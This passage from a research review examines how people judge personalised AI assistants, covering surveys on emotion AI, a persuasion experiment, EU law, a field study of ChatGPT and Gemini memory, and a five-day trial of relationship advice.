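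Roemmich and Andalibi asked a representative sample of 300 American adults, and another 385 people from minority groups or with mental illness, to judge 56 scenarios about inferring a worker's or patient's emotions. The scenarios varied in the type of data used and the purpose of the inference. Judgements were generally unfavourable, but they clearly differed by purpose. At work, people were more positive about improving safety or supporting the mental health of a whole group, and more negative about medical diagnosis. In healthcare, they were negative about all but one purpose, even though most of these purposes supported patients' care.

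The sample from minority groups and people with mental illness was more worried about privacy than the general sample, but more positive about purposes that might improve support or access to care. University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard marginalized voices ring out against emotion AI* describes another American survey that found a different pattern. People of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than White people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. An average for the whole population can hide such differences.

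The scenarios also compared images and video with speech and text, which could have helped to separate objections to the camera from objections to the inference. However, Roemmich and Andalibi's manuscript gives contradictory accounts of which pair people judged more harshly.

### Does personal information make an assistant more persuasive?

An assistant that knows someone is lonely or anxious could use that knowledge to influence them. Bakir, Laffer and McStay (2024) studied how British adults view manipulation through emotional AI, and concluded that the public needs protection. This worry assumes that AI can change people's minds and that personal information makes it better at doing so, though the first claim is better supported.

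Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested both with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve a risk budget that experts had recommended. They then questioned an assistant that gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. For half the participants, it explained these arguments in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, for instance by comparing flood sensors to patient monitors for a nurse. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

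They measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts, from 0 to 100. Compared with the neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations:

- Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive.
- Warmth alone also made it about 7 points less persuasive.
- With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference small enough to be chance.

Neither change had a detectable effect on decisions. With each version of the assistant, between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who first approved the budget later rejected it. There was no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. But only 9.5 per cent of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistant's arguments had a large effect, even without information about the participants.

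Other experiments on tailoring have had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues describe a study of 77,000 people in which tailoring didn't make political messages more persuasive, and another in which a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people better than humans did. In a third set of experiments, tailoring looked like the most effective strategy until the researchers added a group that received untailored answers and found no significant difference.

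These null results are only partly reassuring. Explaining flood barriers in nursing terms is very different from exploiting someone's loneliness, and Yazan and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better than tailoring to demographics or opinions. The budget decision also had no consequences for participants. Even if tailoring is harmless, fear of manipulation could still have lowered the PRISM-X scores.

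### What EU law covers

The European Union bans emotion AI in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety uses (*Emotion AI will not fix the workplace*, Interactions, 2025). The article dates the ban to 1 August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, but the ban did not apply until 2 February 2025.

As adopted in 2024, the act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an employer's chatbot that infers a worker's mood from typed messages, although the worker might find this just as intrusive. It also doesn't stop people from using a mood-reading assistant at home. A separate rule prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

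The GDPR gives health data special protection, so companies may process them only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. Biometric data receive this protection only when a company uses them to identify someone. A camera that detected a smile without identifying the user might fall outside the rule, but a note that the user is probably depressed would almost certainly count as health data.

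### A wristband for a health goal

The only bodily sensing PRISM-X asked about was by camera. Suppose someone training for a 10-kilometre run shares heart-rate data from their wristband so that an assistant can plan their week. This case differs from the PRISM-X description in the sensor, the measurement, the purpose and who decides to share the data.

The available evidence suggests the wristband would score higher for acceptability. Heart rate ranked as less concerning than eye tracking or video in the headset study, and HopeBot participants were comfortable volunteering health information for a clear purpose. But neither study tested the combination, and the size of the difference is unknown.

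An experiment could separate the four features. Cameras can estimate a person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, so researchers could describe the same measurement from two sensors:

| Scenario | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| Your wristband measures your pulse. You share it so that the assistant can plan your training. | – |
| Your camera measures your pulse. You share it so that the assistant can plan your training. | The sensor |
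| Your camera measures your pulse. The assistant uses it by default to plan your training. | Who decides |
| Your camera measures your pulse. The assistant uses it by default to adjust its tone. | The purpose |
| Your camera reads your facial expression. The assistant uses it by default to adjust its tone. | The measurement |

A large drop between the first two rows would mean that people object to the camera itself, and a developer could offer the same feature with a wristband. A large drop at the third row would suggest that they object to the default setting, which is cheaper to change than the hardware. The order of the changes could affect the results, so a full experiment would also need to test the other combinations. Until someone runs that experiment, the PRISM-X score is a poor guide to how people would feel about sharing data from a wearable device.

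## What people do after using a personalised assistant

Most of the judgements so far come from people rating descriptions, such as a camera that tracks their face or a model that can see all their old chats. In two studies, people used personalised assistants. In spring 2025, 800 people opened their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts for researchers and said at the end whether they would keep personalisation on. In a trial published in September 2026, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice every day for five days. Acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI grew in the trial. Support for personalisation appeared to fall sharply among the account holders, but that drop is much less certain than it looks.

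### What ChatGPT users knew about memory

The account holders took part in the field study by Wang and colleagues, which also collected the film and restaurant suggestions described earlier. The researchers took the 400 ChatGPT users through these steps:

1. Open the settings page, make sure memory is on and look at the list of saved memories.
2. Decide whether to copy the list into the survey.
3. Say whether they had known about memory, whether they planned to remove anything and whether they would use the feature.
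4. Check their custom instructions, ask ChatGPT "What is my name?" and paste in 13 standard questions.
5. Say whether they wanted to see instructions for turning personalisation off.

Sixty-eight per cent of participants had not known that ChatGPT's memory feature existed. Some had little reason to know, because ChatGPT had stored nothing about them, but 55 per cent of the 238 people with at least one stored memory hadn't known either. For people who didn't know about the feature, continued use of ChatGPT is not evidence of whether they accepted it. More people may know about it now, because companies have since promoted it heavily.

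People can't reliably find out what information an assistant has about them by asking it. Of the 251 people who had put their name in ChatGPT's settings, 97 got the reply that it didn't know their name. ChatGPT gave a name for 36 of the 149 others, who had not provided one, and 15 of those names were wrong.

After reading their lists, 23 per cent of the people with stored memories planned to remove something, 36 per cent thought they might and 42 per cent wanted no changes. Among ChatGPT users, 91 per cent said they would use memory. People who want to use memory may still want to remove some items, such as a mention of a divorce, while keeping others, such as a nut allergy.

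### Forty cents for a list of memories

The researchers offered a random half of the ChatGPT users an extra $0.40 for a copy of their memories and asked the other half to share them for no extra payment. The table covers the 238 people who had any memories.

| | Offered nothing | Offered $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| People with stored memories | 118 | 120 |
| Shared the list | 25 (21%) | 53 (44%) |
| Refused | 93 (79%) | 67 (56%) |

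Sharing was 23 percentage points higher among people offered money, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35. Because the offer was assigned at random, it almost certainly caused the increase. The lists people shared included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, information about friends and children and, in one case, the user's plan to look into Claude as an alternative.

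A simple way to interpret the result is to suppose that people share their list when:

payment + wish to help > effort + privacy cost

Each person's net cost of sharing is the right-hand side minus their wish to help. This cost was below zero for about 21 per cent of people, so they shared without payment. It was between zero and $0.40 for another 23 per cent, and above $0.40 for the remaining 56 per cent.

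The experiment can't separate privacy concerns from other burdens, such as effort. Wang and colleagues argue that effort mattered little, because everyone had to open the list anyway. But copying and pasting takes time, and at the study's rate of $12 an hour, $0.40 is two minutes' pay. Some people who took the money may have had no objection to sharing and only wanted payment for the extra work.

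The recipient matters too. Here the recipients were university researchers who promised not to publish anything that could identify participants. Someone might trust them with a list but refuse to give it to an advertiser. Others might be happy for ChatGPT to use the list but see no reason to show it to strangers. Because OpenAI already had the lists, the payment measured willingness to give the data to someone new rather than to let an assistant use it.

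### The privacy paradox

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as an example of the privacy paradox, in which people voice concern about privacy yet give data away for small rewards. They compare it with an earlier experiment in which an offer of pizza cut the share of made-up answers from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Both incentives changed behaviour by about a factor of two, but only a small minority in the pizza experiment withheld real answers without the offer, whereas four in five people in the field study refused to share their memories unpaid.

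To show a privacy paradox, researchers need to find people who say they care a great deal about privacy but sell their data cheaply. The $0.40 test compared people who got an offer with people who didn't; it didn't compare what each person said with what they did. Someone who sells a list of five notes about Python for 40 cents doesn't contradict anything they said about privacy, and the majority who refused the money acted as concerned people would.

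Many researchers doubt that disclosing data for little in return shows that people's concern about privacy is insincere. One argument is that people often don't know what they are giving away. They can't switch off a feature they have never heard of, or choose a more private assistant if they can't tell which one it is. *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, a study with 486 survey participants and 16 interviewees, argues that existing safeguards protect systems but do little to help users make meaningful choices.

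Another reply is that general concern about privacy and a decision to share particular information are about different things. A person may worry about companies profiling them but willingly describe a rash to a chatbot because they want to know whether to see a doctor. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes privacy judgements as highly contextual and concludes that people need support to protect themselves during a conversation. On this view, a survey question about "privacy" can't predict what someone will do, because it leaves out who gets the data and what the person gets in return.

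Both replies explain everyday use of memory well. More than half the people with stored memories didn't know about them, so they had made no choice that could contradict their concerns. But neither reply explains the effect of the 40-cent payment. Participants had just looked at their lists, so they knew what they would be sharing, and the recipient and purpose were the same with or without payment. Most likely, about a quarter of them objected only mildly, or only to the effort. This finding concerns a minority and doesn't show that people in general are insincere about privacy.

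### The fall from 91 to 26 per cent

At the end of the study, only about a quarter of participants said they preferred to keep personalisation on. The Gemini users followed a similar procedure, but Gemini had no memory list at the time and drew on their Google searches instead.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Had not known about the feature | 68% | 67% |
| Said they would use it, early in the session | 91% | 92% |
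| Preferred to keep personalisation on, at the end | 26% | 27% |
| Asked for instructions for turning it off | 26% | 33% |

In a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that experience matters far more than information. On their reading, people approved of personalisation in principle but changed their minds when they saw it in use. If so, surveys like PRISM-X could greatly overstate how acceptable people would find these features in practice.

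The wording of the two questions makes this hard to accept at face value. Early on, participants answered yes or no to "Will you use this memory feature in your ChatGPT usage?" The final question was "Would you like to see instructions for turning off this personalization feature?" It offered three answers:

- Yes.
- No, because they already knew how to turn it off and would do so themselves.
- No, because they preferred to keep personalisation on.

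Two of the three answers counted as wanting to turn personalisation off. Participants who were merely curious about the instructions had to choose "yes", and those who hadn't decided had no option. If the percentages in the last row of the table refer to all participants, about 48 per cent of ChatGPT users and 40 per cent of Gemini users said they would turn it off themselves. These shares are far higher than the 9 and 8 per cent who had rejected the features earlier, so curiosity can't explain the whole change, even if everyone who asked for instructions was only curious.

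Before the ChatGPT users opened their memories, the researchers had also promised on the survey page that "we will guide you through how you can turn this memory off" at the end. Participants could easily have taken switching off as the last step of the procedure. Some had turned memory on only because the study required it, and for them switching it off would restore their usual setting. The questionnaire didn't record how many people were in this group.

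The separate survey about 60 requests asked a more neutral question, a choice between "on" and "off", and its result fell between the two extremes. More than half of every group chose "on" for chat history. Those participants were imagining a chatbot and had not just tested their own, so experience could still explain some of the difference. But the gap between "more than half" and 26 per cent is much smaller than the gap between 91 and 26 per cent.

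It is also unclear what participants experienced between the two questions. They had pasted in prompts about haircuts, credit cards, films, DNA and blood pressure, and most couldn't tell whether another user would have received the same answers. Some had just seen ChatGPT get their name wrong. They may have turned against personalisation because it was intrusive, inaccurate or of no use to them.

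Nobody checked whether participants switched anything off. The 26 per cent is another stated preference, although participants stated it at the end of a session with a real account. A better test would ask the same neutral question at the start and end, and check the setting a month later. The researchers could also leave out the 13 questions for a random half of participants, to see whether people want to switch anything off even without seeing personalised answers.

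### Five days of relationship advice

Unlike the field study, the trial by Akbulut and colleagues had a control group. Participants talked to an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes each day about a subject such as personal boundaries, forgiveness or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an assistant with no personal information, a running summary of their earlier conversations or a profile based on an intake survey. Participants didn't know which version they had until the end. About 10 per cent of those who finished the first session dropped out later, at similar rates in all three groups.

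People with a personalised assistant agreed more strongly than those without personalisation that the assistant seemed to know them and tailored its answers. But personalisation made little difference to how close they felt to the assistant, how much they regretted sharing information or how creepy they found it. The table gives differences from the group without personalisation, in scale points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published results.

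| Outcome | Memory | Intake survey |
|---|---|---|
| Felt personalised | +0.80 (0.62 to 0.98) | +0.94 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Closeness | +0.03 (−0.23 to 0.28) | +0.06 (−0.20 to 0.32) |
| Regret about sharing | +0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) | +0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) |
| Creepiness | −0.19 (−0.44 to 0.06) | −0.06 (−0.31 to 0.19) |

A figure caption in the paper suggests that the intake survey may increase regret and that memory reduces creepiness. The statistics support neither claim, because both intervals include zero, but they make it unlikely that memory made the assistant much creepier.

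The absence of creepiness is surprising given the theory of contextual integrity, which would predict some discomfort when information given for one purpose is used for another. The researchers presented the intake survey as a check on who could take part. It asked about illness, debt, politics and personality, and the assistant then used one group's answers in conversation.

The assistant's instructions may explain why the trial found so little. In the system prompt, the researchers told the assistant to personalise its suggestions without mentioning the user information behind them. For example, it could recommend the library as a good, quiet spot to someone who liked quiet places, without referring to that preference. The researchers also told it not to speculate about traits that participants hadn't stated. The trial is therefore good evidence about assistants that discreetly use information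 people have supplied, but not about assistants that infer traits such as loneliness from people's emails and mention them.

#### Advice and reliance

After the first session, people with personalised assistants were less inclined to follow the advice than people with the control version. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.34 points for the memory version and 0.39 for the intake survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that seems to know you too soon can feel presumptuous. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on and differed from the control only in its instructions. The researchers acknowledge that those instructions may account for the gap. Over the five days, the gap for the intake survey version shrank by about half.

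The researchers also tested reliance by asking participants to list uses for a paperclip. Participants believed they would earn $0.10 for each valid use and a $2 bonus if all were valid, but everyone received the full amount. An assistant offered ten sensible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. Personalisation didn't lead people to accept more impossible suggestions. Participants whose assistant had memory accepted about half a sensible suggestion more on average, but the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

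Only one of the outcomes Akbulut and colleagues had registered in advance clearly differed between the groups. People whose assistant used the intake survey ended the trial relatively more comfortable asking an expert, such as a therapist, for advice than people without personalisation did. Memory of past conversations had no such effect. The researchers suggest that an assistant drawing on a large file of facts feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and can take a person's place. The trial didn't test this explanation, but the result suggests that the source of the data can matter even when people notice about the same amount of personalisation.

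#### What people shared

A language model counted how often participants disclosed feelings, opinions, experiences or facts about themselves. Without personalisation, the count grew by 0.156 per session. With memory, it grew by a further 0.096:

- Without personalisation: 4 × 0.156 ≈ 0.6 more disclosures on day five than on day one.
- With memory: 4 × (0.156 + 0.096) ≈ 1.0 more.

The counts averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without over the five days, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The evidence is stronger for faster growth than for a higher average, but the growth result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

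Participants' own reports didn't show this difference. All groups described their conversations as more intimate as the days went on, at about the same rate. Participants whose assistant had memory may have shared more than they realised. But the researchers had asked whether the conversation felt "intimate or deep", not how many things people had revealed. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences, and people can share more of these without feeling that the conversation has become deeper.

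The mismatch between what people report and what they disclose is still a reason for acceptability researchers to treat self-reports with caution. A person who says that memory hasn't changed how openly they talk may be right about the mood of their chats but still give the assistant more information to store. The assistant can also use each disclosure in later answers, so a small daily difference could grow over months.

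### Why acceptance rose in every group

Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they were with statements about what is acceptable for people in general. Their average ratings rose for all four:

| It is acceptable for people to... | Average rise, in scale points |
|---|---|
| share intimate information about themselves with AI | 0.74 |
| have friendships with AI | 0.47 |
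| seek emotional support and care from AI | 0.45 |
| seek advice from AI | 0.17 |

Personalisation can't explain the rise in the first row, because people without it changed about as much as people with it. For seeking advice, the rise was slightly smaller in both personalised groups. Everyone had daily contact with an assistant that they found more competent and useful as the week went on.

Familiarity probably accounts for part of the change. Someone who has told an AI about a quarrel with a friend and received sensible advice has evidence that such conversations can help, and has seen no harm from it. People also like to think their own behaviour is reasonable, so after five days of confiding in a chatbot, they would find it awkward to say that nobody should. But participants also became more accepting of friendships with AI, which they hadn't been asked to form, so self-justification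 is unlikely to be the only cause.

Taking part in the study may itself have raised participants' ratings. Researchers at a large AI company paid them to talk to an AI about their relationships, which suggests that other people consider this acceptable. Participants also answered the same statements twice, and the trial had no group that answered both questionnaires without talking to an AI, so it can't show how much change to expect from repetition alone. Dropouts could also have made the rise look larger if people who grew uncomfortable were the most likely to leave.

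#### What this means for one-off surveys

A change of 0.74 points is large by the standards of acceptability research. On a seven-point scale, which the trial used for its other questions about comfort, it is about an eighth of the range, equivalent to 12 points on PRISM-X's scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM-X, chat history scored 12 points below written instructions. If a week of use raised the score for chat history by that much and didn't change the score for written instructions, the gap would close.

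Nobody has shown that using a personalised assistant changes how acceptable people find different sources of data. The trial asked about sharing intimate information, not about sources of data, and using an assistant with memory didn't make people more accepting than using one without it. Still, the result is a good reason to report any acceptability score with its date and the respondents' level of experience with assistants. PRISM-X participants had used language models, but most had probably never used one that monitored their face, so their rating of 35.8 for physiological signals is a first reaction to an unfamiliar idea and could rise or fall with use.

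If acceptance rises with use, that would not prove that people's first reaction was mistaken. In five days, people can learn that an assistant gives useful advice, but that is usually too short a time to discover a data leak, a misleading profile or a growing dependence on the assistant. If a company switches a feature on by default and later reports high acceptance, it may be measuring how used to the feature people have become.

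An earlier longitudinal trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe also suggests that one attitude can change without others. People found an AI with access to past chats no more likeable or engaging than one without, and it didn't affect their social or emotional health. However, they came to see it more as a friend than as a tool, a change that a survey measuring only comfort would not have detected.

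### Exposure and inspection

Seeing what an assistant had stored about them does not explain why people's support fell in the field study. ChatGPT users had already opened their memories when they gave the 91 per cent answer, and support fell by the same 65 points among Gemini users, who had no memory list to open. The two studies therefore can't be summarised as use making people more accepting and seeing the stored data making them less so.

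The 23 per cent who planned to remove something for reasons such as privacy are the better evidence that inspection can put people off. Together with the interviews by Monteiro and colleagues and the research on visible memory that Xu and colleagues cite, this suggests that inspection lowers acceptance when it reveals something unexpected, and may raise it when it shows that the assistant has kept only a few ordinary details, such as "vegetarian" and "lives in Leeds".

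The studies also asked about different things. Someone can become more tolerant of other people confiding in AI while deciding to switch off memory in their own account. Participants also had different reasons to value the assistant. In the trial, it helped them with a relationship they cared about, and its instructions kept it from drawing attention to their data. In the field study, participants toured the settings page and then worked through a list of test questions, which often reminded them of their data but gave them little help with anything they needed.

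An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people an assistant with memory and dividing them at random into four groups:

| | Memory list hidden | Memory list shown |
|---|---|---|
| No conversations between the two questionnaires | Effect of answering twice | Effect of inspection |
| A week of useful conversations | Effect of use | Effect of use and inspection together |

All participants would start with some stored chats and say, before and after using the assistant, whether they would like memory on or off in their own account. If acceptance rose with use only when the list of what the assistant had kept was hidden, the rise would depend on people not seeing that information. If it rose just as much when the list was shown, people would be accepting memory with a better idea of what it involves.
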